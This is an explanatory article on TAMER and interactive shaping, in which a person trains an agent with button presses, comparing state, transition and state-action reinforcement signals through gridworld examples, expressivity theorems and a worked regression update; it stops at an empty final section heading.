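# Learning a Human Trainer's Reinforcement Signal as a Function of States

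## What does it mean to train an agent by reinforcing it by hand?

In interactive shaping, a person trains a computer program or a robot by watching it act and sending it positive or negative signals, often by pressing one of two keys. The learner, called an *agent*, adjusts its behaviour in response. Nobody has to write a scoring rule for the task. The central method in this literature is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced in 2008. A TAMER agent fits a function that predicts the person's signals, then picks the action with the highest prediction. The function's input can be a situation, a change of situation, or a situation paired with an action, and the choice affects what a person can teach.

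In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train agents to play Tetris and nineteen train agents to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The trainers sat at a screen and pressed one key for good behavior and another for bad. They knew what counted as a high score but nothing about the learning algorithm, and at least a quarter of the trainers in each task could not program. The script for Tetris trainers from outside computer science, published in *Supplemental site for Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), allowed about ten minutes for practice and about fifteen for the experiment.

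Two words need keeping apart. *Human reinforcement* is the positive or negative number that the watching person sends. *Reward* is a number that comes with the task, because a programmer wrote a rule for it. (The 2008 paper still used "reward" for both.)

### A robot on six squares

Take a small robot on a floor of six squares, with a charging dock on square 3.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 (dock) |
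| 4 | 5 | 6 |

The *state*, s, is what the agent needs to know about its situation. Here it is the number of the robot's square. The *actions*, a, are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *transition function*, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. On a dry floor, T(5, right, 6) is 1. On a wet floor, it might be 0.8, with a 0.2 chance that the wheels spin and the robot stays on square 5.

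Now suppose a programmer adds a reward: 10 for the move that reaches the dock, where the run ends, and 0 for every other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much less later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts on square 4 and goes right, right and up collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so the same trip has a return of 0.

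Two *value functions* describe how good a position is. V^π(s) is the return to expect from state s under policy π. Q^π(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γV^π(s′)]

where E stands for the average over whatever chance events there are. Under the best policy on a dry floor, V is 10 on squares 2 and 6, 9 on squares 1 and 5, and 8.1 on square 4. On square 5, Q is 9 for right and for up, 8.1 for down (a wasted bump against the wall) and 7.29 for left. The reward for each of those four moves is 0. So a robot on square 5 gets no immediate guidance from the reward, and a reinforcement learning algorithm has to work out the differences by tracing the 10 at the dock back through earlier moves, over many trips.

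A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP without its reward function R is written MDP\R, a notation that Knox and Stone took from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 work on learning from demonstrations. In the MDP\R version of the floor, the robot can still drive around, but nothing in the task makes docking better than sitting in a corner, so a person has to provide that preference.

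### The shaping problem

Knox and Stone stated the general problem in 2009. An agent passes through states s₁, s₂, … and chooses an action in each. A trainer who understands a predefined performance measure watches the agent and occasionally sends positive or negative numbers, h₁, h₂, …, that correlate with the trainer's opinion of the agent's recent state-action pairs. The problem is how the agent can learn, from this input alone, the policy that does best on the performance measure.

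The wording allows for how a real person gives feedback. Signals arrive only occasionally, so the agent needs a way to handle periods without feedback. The signals correlate with the trainer's opinion but are not identical to it, and they concern recent behaviour, not necessarily the last move. The agent also has to do well on a measure it cannot observe. In the Tetris experiment, that measure was the number of lines cleared, which the experimenters counted but the agent did not use.

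"Shaping" has two meanings. In animal psychology, where B. F. Skinner developed the technique, it means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to a target behaviour. Reinforcement learning researchers more often use it to mean adding an extra signal to a task's existing reward. Knox and Stone meant the first sense, and TAMER does not combine the trainer's signal with a task reward.

### What evaluation asks of a person

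A person can teach the robot to reach its dock in other ways. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, sorted the methods into showing, telling and shaping. To show the robot the way, a person drives it by remote control from square 4 to square 3 while the agent records the action taken in each state. ALVINN, a neural network that steered a car in 1989, learned this way from camera images and the position of the steering wheel as a human drove. To tell the robot the way, a person gives it advice, which is an action to take whenever some condition holds, such as "on square 4 or 5, go right."

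Both carry more information than a key press. Driving the robot along the bottom row once shows it what to do on three squares. Pressing "bad" after it goes left on square 5 rules out one of four actions but doesn't show which of the others to try.

Demonstrating a task or giving advice takes skills that evaluation does not. A demonstrator must be able to do the task, and Knox and Stone mention robots with too many actuators for a simple interface and simulated helicopters that only an expert can fly. An adviser must put the advice into words, which in 2009 usually meant a scripting language. Language models have since made that much easier, but they do not help with another difficulty Knox and Stone raised, that a person may see that the agent did badly and have no idea why. Evaluation only requires someone who can watch, judge and press a key, or as Knox and colleagues put it, "everyone's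 a critic." Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, make the same point with the example of a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but can still give useful feedback.

It is less clear how much easier evaluation is. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, argued that judging a performance takes less thought than giving one, but they offered this as an intuition and did not measure it. In some tasks, the trainer also has nothing to judge at the time, because part of the behaviour is out of sight or its results show up much later. Knox and Stone expected a good learner eventually to combine all of these methods.

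### Clickers, Cobot and a kitchen

Reinforcing a robot by hand draws heavily on methods used to train dogs. A click means nothing to a dog at first, so the trainer follows it with a treat, about 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone excites the dog. After that, the trainer can use the click to mark progress. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, the trainer first clicks for the slightest turn of the head to the right, later clicks only for a turn of the body, and gives the treat for the full circle.

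Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) applied this method to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. *Training of autonomous robots*, a patent on clicker training for the same robot, replaces the click with the word "good" and the treat with a pat on the head or the word "Bravo". When the robot hears "good", it tries behaviours close to the one it has just performed. When it hears "Bravo", it stores the behaviour, or the whole sequence, with the command word the trainer says next. The designers define closeness beforehand, either by listing characteristics of each behaviour, such as its starting posture and the body part it uses, or by drawing a graph of likely transitions. The trainer's signal therefore guides a search through predefined behaviours, and the robot never forms a general estimate of what its trainer will approve of.

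Blumberg, Downie and colleagues (2002) did something similar with a simulated dog in *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*. The dog learned sequences of several actions and linked them to spoken cues. Knox and Stone criticized both projects for not testing their animals against an explicit performance measure, which made it hard to know whether the methods would work on other tasks.

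Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as changing the topic, introducing two users to each other or saying nothing. Users could type "reward" or "punish", or give weaker reward with a "hug" and weaker punishment with a "spank". In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues fed these signals to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which credited the current action and passed some of the credit back to earlier ones. They kept a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room.

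Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments, about one for every twenty actions. They came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave twenty or fewer. User M gave 594, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose a word game called "roll call" with probability 0.99, which matched the feedback. Yet the average reward fell over the five months. Isbell and colleagues attribute this to people getting bored with things they had once liked and to satisfied people no longer giving feedback. By the usual measure of reinforcement learning, Cobot got worse during the same months in which it learned what its most dedicated trainers wanted, which is a strong reason not to treat a person as just another source of reward.

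A second warning came from *Sophie's Kitchen*, an MIT Media Lab simulation in which a person trained a virtual robot. The robot used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of Q for every state and action. It added the person's number to the reward from the task and sought the largest discounted total. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal set out to test the assumption behind such systems that a number from a person works like an ordinary reward. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a paper with the same main title, found that people also used the signal to encourage what they hoped the robot would do next.

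Suppose the robot on the six squares has just moved from 6 back to 5, and the trainer presses "good" to encourage it to turn round. An ordinary learner treats this as a reward for moving back to 5. When Thomaz and Breazeal modified their robot to take guidance as well as feedback, its learning improved significantly on several measures in a second user study.

### Modelling the trainer

TAMER learns to predict the person's signal instead of assuming it is a reward to accumulate. Knox and Stone did this in 2008 with supervised learning, which means fitting a function to examples with known answers. Each move supplied an example, with the states before and after the move as the input and the number the trainer gave as the answer. Their 2009 papers instead write the trainer's function as H(s, a), with a state and an action as input. The agent's fitted version is Ĥ, the *reinforcement model*.

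Suppose the robot goes left on square 5 and the trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1. The model had predicted 0, so the error is −1, and the update lowers the prediction for going left there. The next time the robot is on square 5, left ranks below the alternatives, so it tries another move. If the trainer presses "good", the prediction for that move rises. The trainer's criticism thus makes the robot explore. Knox and Stone found that always taking the action with the highest prediction was enough in their tasks, though they expected it to fail where the trainer does not know about some action or cannot tell what it is worth.

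When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER leaves its model, Ĥ, unchanged, and the agent can keep acting on it after the trainer leaves. The trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped because the agent is already doing well. With Cobot, by contrast, a user who fell silent out of satisfaction lowered the average reward.

The agent also looks only one step ahead, picking the action with the highest predicted immediate reinforcement, as if γ were 0. With the programmer's reward, it would have no basis for choosing on square 5, where all four moves earn 0. But a trainer who can see the dock will press "good" for right and "bad" for left straight away, because of where those moves lead, so the presses resemble Q more than R. Zhang and colleagues divide the field into methods that treat feedback as reward and methods that treat it as value. They put TAMER in the second group and interpret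 its feedback as roughly the Q function of a policy the trainer has in mind.

The first reading remained in use. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that counted a press as a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 and no press as 0. The system learned useful policies from consistent trainers and worse ones from inconsistent trainers.

In 2009, Knox and colleagues suggested that people consider future consequences with each press, but this was one of several conjectures that nobody had yet tested in experiments. They were still confident enough to argue that running reinforcement learning on top of H would waste computation, since H already defines a policy. In practice, an agent that adds up reinforcement over time can also go wrong with trainers who mostly praise.

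The model need not get the trainer's numbers right. What matters is the order of the actions within each state:

Ĥ(s, a₁) > Ĥ(s, a₂) exactly when H(s, a₁) > H(s, a₂)

If this holds for every pair of actions, acting on Ĥ and acting on H produce the same policy. The condition is stricter than necessary, since an agent that always takes the highest-ranked action only needs Ĥ to rank the right action first. Real trainers require even less. Knox and colleagues observed that people usually have a set of policies they would accept as good enough, and suggested that the set may grow when the trainer is bored and shrink when the agent does better than expected.

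Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that feedback for language models is usually a comparison between two outputs. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. TAMER instead fits its model to numbers that a person gives to single recent moves while the agent is still acting, and it chooses the next move directly from the model's predictions.

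## Is the signal attached to states, to changes of state, or to actions?

Suppose the robot on the six squares moves right from square 5 to square 6, and the trainer presses "good". The trainer might like square 6, the change from 5 to 6, or the decision to go right. One press doesn't show which. The designer has to choose an interpretation in advance because that choice determines what the reinforcement model takes as input.

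| Signal | Written | What "good" means for this move |
|---|---|---|
| State signal | H(s) | Square 6 is a good place to be |
| Transition signal | H(s, s′) | Getting from 5 to 6 is good |
| State-action signal | H(s, a) | Going right on square 5 is good |
| Full signal | H(s, a, s′) | Going right on 5 and ending up on 6 is good |

A state signal pays on arrival, so this move earns H(6).

On square 4, in the corner, going left and going down both end in a bump that leaves the robot on 4. A state-action signal can give the two bumps different values, but a transition signal can't, because both are a change from 4 to 4. Going right on square 5 usually leads to 6, but the wet floor sometimes leaves the robot on 5. Here a transition signal can give the slip a lower value than the success, while a state-action signal has a single value for both. The full signal handles both cases but has the most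 values to learn.

### Converting one signal into another

To turn a state signal into a state-action signal, average over the places where the action might lead:

H(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) H(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. If H(6) is 1 and H(5) is 0, then going right on square 5 scores 1 on the dry floor and 0.8 on the wet one. The same averaging turns a transition signal or a full signal into a state-action signal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that for a fixed MDP the full form is therefore no more general than the state-action form. An agent that maximises expected totals will choose the same actions with either form.

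The stored 0.8 is accurate only while the transition probabilities stay fixed. If the wet floor dries out, H(6) is still 1, but the 0.8 is out of date. Computing the average also requires a transition model, T, which button presses do not provide. The designer has to supply it, or the agent has to learn it by driving around.

The reverse conversion, from H(s, a) to a state signal, works only if the state includes the action. If the state is the robot's square plus its last action, the six squares become 6 × 4 = 24 states. In general, this multiplies the number of states by the number of actions. The state may also need to include the previous square. A robot that is on square 6 after going right may have come from square 5, or it may have already been on 6 and hit the wall. H(s, a) can differ between these cases, and telling them apart takes up to 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 states. This is possible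 in principle, but the agent has to learn about all of these states from a trainer who only occasionally presses a key.

### Looking one step ahead

A myopic agent, meaning one with γ = 0, cannot choose an action by scoring its current state. On square 5, Ĥ(5) is the same whether the agent goes left, right, up or down. The agent can instead score the states it might reach next and choose the action with the highest Σ T(s, a, s′) Ĥ(s′), but this requires predicting one step ahead. With a state-action model, the agent doesn't need to predict, since it can look up Ĥ(5, right) directly.

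A state model needs the prediction, but it has less to learn than a state-action model. From one press on arrival at square 5, the agent learns about going right from 4, down from 2 and left from 6, which a state-action model would have to learn separately. This sharing helps only if the trainer judges square 5 the same way wherever the robot came from, and often the trainer won't. For example, moving from 4 to 5 brings the robot closer to the dock, but moving from 6 to 5 takes it further away. If the trainer presses "good" for the first move and "bad" for the second, a state model gets contradictory labels for the same square.

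### Two versions of TAMER

The 2008 version of TAMER, which learned from the states before and after each move, used a transition signal. Knox and Stone had the agent describe each state by a list of numbers, or *features*, f(s), and describe an action only by how it would change them:

Δf = f(s′) − f(s)

These are *state-change features*, which Knox and Stone called "delta-features". The algorithms subtract the current values from the next ones, although one sentence in the paper reverses the order. Knox and Stone suggested that the effects of an action are arguably equivalent to the action itself. The equivalence fails for the two bumps on square 4 if the trainer cares which wall the robot hits.

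The agent needs the transition function to compute Δf for moves it has not made yet. Knox and Stone assumed that the agent already had this function, and added that an agent could learn it instead. They expected small errors in the model to do little harm because the agent looks only one step ahead.

Tetris does not quite fit this scheme, because the game draws each new piece at random from seven types. The agent can predict the board after it places the current piece, but not the next piece. Knox and Stone therefore had the agent evaluate the *afterstate*, the board with the current piece in place and any full lines removed, before the new piece appears. The features include the ten column heights, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of holes, none of which depends on the new piece.

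For tasks where chance affects the result of the move itself, Knox and Stone proposed averaging the features of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. This gives exactly the expected prediction if the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It generally doesn't if the model is nonlinear, because the prediction for the averaged features can differ from the average of the predictions.

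When Knox and Stone switched to H(s, a) in 2009, their Tetris agent's feature function began taking a state and an action, but it used them to work out the afterstate and still returned the difference between the two feature lists. The two definitions are nearly equivalent in Tetris because an action is a final placement, so the board and the action together determine the afterstate. For Mountain Car, the valley-driving task, Knox and Stone computed features directly from the state and action, and the agent did not need to predict the next state.

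### What a linear model of changes can learn

Suppose the reinforcement model is linear, with weights w. (The agent adjusts the weights after each press to reduce its error.) For an action that leads to s′, the prediction is

Ĥ = w·(f(s′) − f(s)) = w·f(s′) − w·f(s)

The agent compares actions from a single state, so f(s) is the same for all of them. Subtracting w·f(s) shifts every score by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The agent therefore picks the same action as it would by ranking the next states by w·f(s′).

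For example, suppose the only feature is the number of moves to the dock, and its weight is −1. The robot is on square 5, two moves from the dock.

| Action | Next square | Moves to dock | Score from change | Score of next square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 6 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Up | 2 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Down | 5 (bump) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Left | 4 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

The last two columns differ by 2 in every row, so they rank the actions identically.

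The subtraction still matters for learning. The trainer who pressed "good" for the move from square 4 to 5 and "bad" for the move from 6 to 5 gave contradictory labels for square 5. But the moves change the distance to the dock by −1 and +1, and a weight of −1 on that change fits both presses exactly. So state-change features can fit feedback about progress, even though the agent acts on a ranking of states.

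Such a model also has limits that the formula H(s, s′) does not suggest. It ranks next states in the same order whatever the current state is. It predicts exactly 0 for any move that leaves the features unchanged, so it cannot learn a negative value for bumping into a wall, however many times the trainer presses "bad". This matters less in Tetris, where every placement adds four blocks. Its predictions around any closed loop also add up to 0, because each f(s) is added as often as it is subtracted. A designer can avoid these limits by adding features that combine the current state with the next one, or by using the action as an input.

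### A patrol that no state signal can teach

In this example, a robot moves around a ring of three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2 clockwise. From each cell, it can move clockwise or anticlockwise. Its trainer wants it to patrol clockwise forever.

Suppose the trainer uses a state signal and the agent may be as far-sighted as it likes. Let W(s′) be the total worth of arriving in s′, which is the signal on arrival plus the discounted value of the best that can follow:

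W(s′) = H(s′) + γV(s′)

For clockwise to be strictly better in every cell, three inequalities have to hold.

| Robot in cell | Clockwise leads to | Anticlockwise leads to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | W(1) > W(2) |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | W(2) > W(0) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | W(0) > W(1) |

Together they require W(1) > W(2) > W(0) > W(1), which is impossible. The discount factor makes no difference, because W(s′) depends on the cell the robot enters and not on how it got there. Rewarding the robot for its current cell doesn't help either, since both actions then receive the same immediate reward and the comparison again depends on the next cells. At best, a state signal can produce a tie by giving every cell the same reward, which makes patrolling clockwise optimal but also makes every other behavior optimal.

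The trainer would press "good" when the robot enters cell 1 from cell 0 and "bad" when it enters from cell 2. If both happen equally often, a model of states averages the two signals to 0, and it does the same for the other two cells. The linear model of state changes also fails. It would have to predict a positive number for each of the three clockwise moves, but its predictions for them add up to 0 around the ring, so they can't all be positive.

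A state-action signal solves the problem by giving 1 for every clockwise move and 0 for every anticlockwise one. With γ = 0.9, going clockwise forever has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while going anticlockwise once and then clockwise forever has a return of 9. The difference is 1 at any discount factor below 1. A transition signal works equally well, with H(0, 1) = H(1, 2) = H(2, 0) = 1 and 0 for the reverse moves. A state signal also works if the state records the last action and the signal is 1 whenever that action was clockwise, but this doubles the number of states from three to six.

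A state signal is enough to teach "reach the dock" on the six squares. With a reward of 10 for arriving on square 3 and nothing elsewhere, a far-sighted agent will find a shortest path from any square. For a myopic agent, a state signal is still enough if it scores each square by its closeness to the dock. A state signal can thus express a preference for being somewhere, but the patrol is a preference about how to move, with no square better than another.

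### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A state-action signal is enough for any single target policy that takes a fixed action in each state. The signal can be 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for every other action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accordingly call this case "rather trivial". *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes a more general result: for any choice of one or more actions in each state, some reward function makes exactly those actions optimal.

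The problem is harder when several policies are acceptable but mixtures of them are not. Suppose the trainer accepts a patrol in either direction, as long as the robot doesn't turn round. If both patrols are optimal, then both actions are optimal in every cell, and so is moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1. TAMER has the same problem, although it never adds up future reinforcement. The 2008 agent breaks ties at random, so if both directions rank equally, it will keep changing direction.

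Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved a general result of this kind. By a Markov reward they mean a fixed function of s, of (s, a) or of (s, a, s′), with no access to earlier history. They considered three definitions of a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all beat the rest
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
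- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions

For each definition, there are combinations of task and environment that no Markov reward can express.

Their main example has two states and two actions, x and y, and the agent must use a different action in each state. The acceptable policies are "x then y" and "y then x". If both are optimal, then x is optimal in each state, so "x then x" is optimal too. Changing the transition function or the discount factor doesn't prevent this.

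Abel and colleagues show that reward can express some more tasks if the acceptable policies are allowed to differ in value, as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. For "anything except y in both states", for example, it is enough to reward x more than y. But this doesn't help with the task of patrolling in either direction, for a reason that comes from one of their proofs. Starting from any policy, an agent can reach an optimal one by improving its action in one state at a time. No step lowers the value, so if the starting policy is acceptable, every policy along the way must be acceptable too. But the two patrols differ in all three cells, and under every policy between them the agent turns round somewhere, which is unacceptable.

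An algorithm can check whether a given task has this problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the task. It compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in exactly one state, writes each comparison as a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and solves the system. It returns a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The algorithm must be able to use any real number as a reward, because the check becomes NP-hard if only finitely many values are available. A trainer with two keys does not easily meet this condition, although a fitted Ĥ can take any value.

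Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are probably harder to express than what people usually want. A trainer who would accept either patrol can pick one and teach that, so the limits of state signals matter more for human trainers.

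The theorem also takes the states as given. If the state records the last action, the trainer can reward the robot for repeating it, which teaches "either direction, but don't turn round". Abel and colleagues acknowledge that history-based rewards raise the question of whether to change the state too, but leave it for later work. They also do not address how a reward affects the learning process.

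Miura (2023) extended the result in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. He gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward function to single out a set of acceptable policies, and showed that a reward made of several numbers instead of one can single out every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

Skalse and Abate argue that the ranking of policies is what matters, since learning algorithms in complex environments rarely find the best one. They proved limits for three kinds of ranking:

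- **Several objectives.** A single reward can express a trade-off between objectives only if the trade-off is a weighted sum. It generally cannot express "maximise whichever objective is doing worst".
- **Risk.** Someone might prefer a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. With γ of at least 0.5, no second reward function can turn the original return into a standard risk-averse version of itself across all trajectories.
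- **Possibilities.** "You should always be able to return to the start state" concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it. For any one environment, some reward expresses this instruction, but no single reward expresses it in all of them.

Similarly, Abel and colleagues showed that a reward function can express a task in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them. What a trainer teaches a robot on one floor may therefore not carry over to another.

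### When a state reward survives a change of dynamics

Suppose someone rewires the robot so that the command "right" moves it left and "left" moves it right. Every state-action score for those commands is now wrong. The scores of the squares are still correct, and the agent can keep using them once it has learned what the commands now do.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this advantage holds in general. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches demonstrations and infers a reward that would explain them. No trainer gives feedback, but the question of what the learned function should take as input is the same.

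Many rewards explain the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, for any function Φ that scores states, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step leaves the best policy unchanged. This is called *potential-based shaping*. The added terms cancel along a path, apart from a starting term that no action can affect, so we cannot tell from the demonstrations alone whether the learned reward includes them. If it does, and it is a function of state and action, then s′ is whatever state the action led to during training, and the training environment's dynamics become part of the reward.

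Fu and colleagues illustrate this with three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either state. The true reward is positive for passing through A and negative for passing through B. A learner could explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well with a reward of +1 for taking a in S and −1 for taking b. If the effects of the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B, an agent with the learned reward still chooses a and keeps visiting B.

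Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. They proved that a learned state-only reward is disentangled for all dynamics, under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's optimal behaviour in training. That behaviour is slightly random, with better actions more likely, so it reveals how much better one action is than another and not just which is best.
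- The training dynamics are "decomposable". Two states count as linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some common state, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

Under these conditions, the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. They also proved, as a converse, that if the true reward is state-only, any learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

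The patrol fails the first condition because no state-only reward describes it. Its transition signal still works after the rewiring, however, because it rewards getting from cell 0 to cell 1 whichever command achieves it. A signal that rewards the command "clockwise" would send the rewired robot the wrong way. A signal is portable here if it depends on what happened and not on which command the robot used.

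Fu and colleagues compared state-only and state-action versions of their algorithm, AIRL. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics. The state-action version did only slightly better than acting at random. In a simulated maze where the opening moved from the left side to the right between training and testing, the state-only version was the only one to reach the goal consistently.

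In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned a reward for running and then had two of its legs shrunk and disabled. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl and scored 130, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. An imitation method that reused its old policy scored −59.

State-only rewards led to worse performance when nothing changed between training and testing. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, a running robot, state-only AIRL scored 892 and the state-action version scored 1,840. A designer who expects the robot's body and surroundings to stay the same therefore has less reason to restrict the reward's input to states.

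*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes cases in which the states are linked as Fu and colleagues require, yet the algorithm does not recover the reward up to a constant. It proposes a different condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P holds the probabilities of moving between states under the best policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. This means that the best policy must not split the states into separate regions that the agent would never leave.

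Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that large environments almost always meet this condition, and they attribute the poor transfer that several groups had reported to unstable training. Their basic argument treats the transition probabilities as random, so any state can lead to any other. The argument is less reassuring for a robot on a floor, which can only reach neighbouring squares, although they also extend it to cases with some known obstacles.

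Even a correct condition may not be enough, because real demonstrators are not perfectly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a two-state, two-action example in which the demonstrators are almost optimal under the learned reward, yet that reward leads to very poor behaviour in a new environment.

One response is to learn from more than one environment. Cao and colleagues calculated that with n states and k actions, a single policy determines only n × (k − 1) of the n × k numbers in a state-action reward. For six squares and four actions, that leaves 6 of 24 numbers undetermined. They proved that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, or two discount factors, can determine the rest up to a constant.

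*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no benefit from choosing among training dynamics when they all revealed the same information about the reward. As the dynamics became more diverse, methods that learned from one fixed environment increasingly stalled, and a method that chose its own training dynamics did better. State-only rewards remain the usual starting point, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as usually better suited to transfer.

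These results do not carry over directly to a person pressing buttons, because they concern rewards that an agent adds up over time, and a trainer's opinion of a square often already includes the route from there to the goal. Suppose the trainer has taught a myopic robot to score each square by its closeness to the dock, and somebody then puts a wall between squares 6 and 3. Square 6 still has a high score. A robot that goes there will rate moving back to 5 below staying put, so it will keep bumping into the walls. An agent that had learned only that the dock is worth 10, and planned its own route, would go back through 5 and 2.

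## How do delayed button presses become a fitted function?

After a designer chooses the model's inputs, the agent has to estimate the weights while the trainer is watching. TAMER does this by *online regression*, updating the fitted function after each new example instead of refitting it on a complete dataset. The original version used a linear model with one hand-tuned number, the *step size* α, which sets how far a single press moves the weights.

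### The algorithm, line by line

Knox and Stone's 2008 agent ran a short loop at every time step, which in Tetris means once per piece. Below, x is the list of state-change features for a move and w is the list of weights.

1. At the start, set every weight to 0. All moves then have a predicted reinforcement of 0, so the agent plays at random.
2. Read h, the number the trainer has sent since the last step. If h is 0, go to line 5.
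3. Compute the error, h − w·x, for the move that the trainer was judging.
4. Add α × error × x to the weights.
5. For each legal move, work out the next state, subtract the current features from the next ones, and multiply by the weights to get a prediction.
6. Make the move with the highest prediction, choosing at random among ties. Store its features, wait for the next step and return to line 2.

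Line 4 is *gradient descent*. The squared error, ½(h − w·x)², falls fastest when the weights move in the direction error × x. A feature that the move left unchanged has a 0 in x, so its weight stays where it is. A feature that changed by 2 gets twice the adjustment of one that changed by 1. (A survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), has a minus sign in this update, which would move the predictions away from the trainer's numbers.)

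The trainer sees a move only as the agent carries it out, and by the time the button press arrives, the agent has already chosen its next move. The agent can therefore make a bad move twice before the first "bad" press takes effect.

In this example, the features are the number of holes and the height of the tallest column in rows, α is 0.1, and both weights start at 0. The agent places a piece that makes one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows, so x = (1, 2). The trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1.

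- Prediction: 0 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 0
- Error: −1 − 0 = −1
- New weights: (0, 0) + 0.1 × (−1) × (1, 2) = (−0.1, −0.2)

The next piece makes no hole and adds one row, so x = (0, 1). The trainer presses "good", or +1.

- Prediction: −0.1 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2
- Error: 1 − (−0.2) = 1.2
- New weights: (−0.1, −0.2) + 0.1 × 1.2 × (0, 1) = (−0.1, −0.08)

Suppose the agent has to choose between making a hole and adding a row. Before the "good" press, it would have made the hole, because −0.1 is higher than −0.2. Afterwards it adds the row, because −0.08 is higher than −0.1. The prediction for adding a row is still negative, even though the trainer has only praised that move, but the agent only needs to know which prediction is higher.

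The "good" press also moved the prediction for the original bad placement from −0.5 to −0.26, further from the −1 that the trainer gave it. Both predictions depend on the height weight, so a press about one placement changes the prediction for the other.

### What silence counts as

In 2008, Knox and Stone treated a move as an "unlabeled sample" if the trainer didn't press a button in response, so line 2 skips the update when h is 0.

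Knox and Stone's earlier rule was to update the model only when feedback came. In their 2014 paper, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the agent instead stores each step with a label of 0 and adds to that label a share of every press that might concern the step. When the step is too old to receive any more, the agent updates the model with the label, which is still 0 if the trainer gave no feedback. In the paper's experiments on a small grid, the agent updated its model at every step, but for an analysis of old Mountain Car data, Knox and Stone kept the earlier rule.

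The two rules can lead to different behaviour. Suppose each action has its own weight, α is 0.1, and the agent predicts 1 for its preferred action and 0.5 for another. The trainer is satisfied and stops pressing. The predictions stay the same if silence is no label, but if silence is a label of 0, each repetition multiplies the preferred action's prediction by 0.9. After seven repetitions it is 0.48, so the agent switches to the other action even though the trainer gave no negative feedback.

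Learning from the trainer's silence is useful when the action no longer deserves praise, but it is a problem when the trainer has only stepped away. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal solved this problem by putting a switch for training on the remote control used to teach a wheeled robot named Nexi. With training off, the robot kept acting on what it had learned but did not update its model.

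### Which step was the press about?

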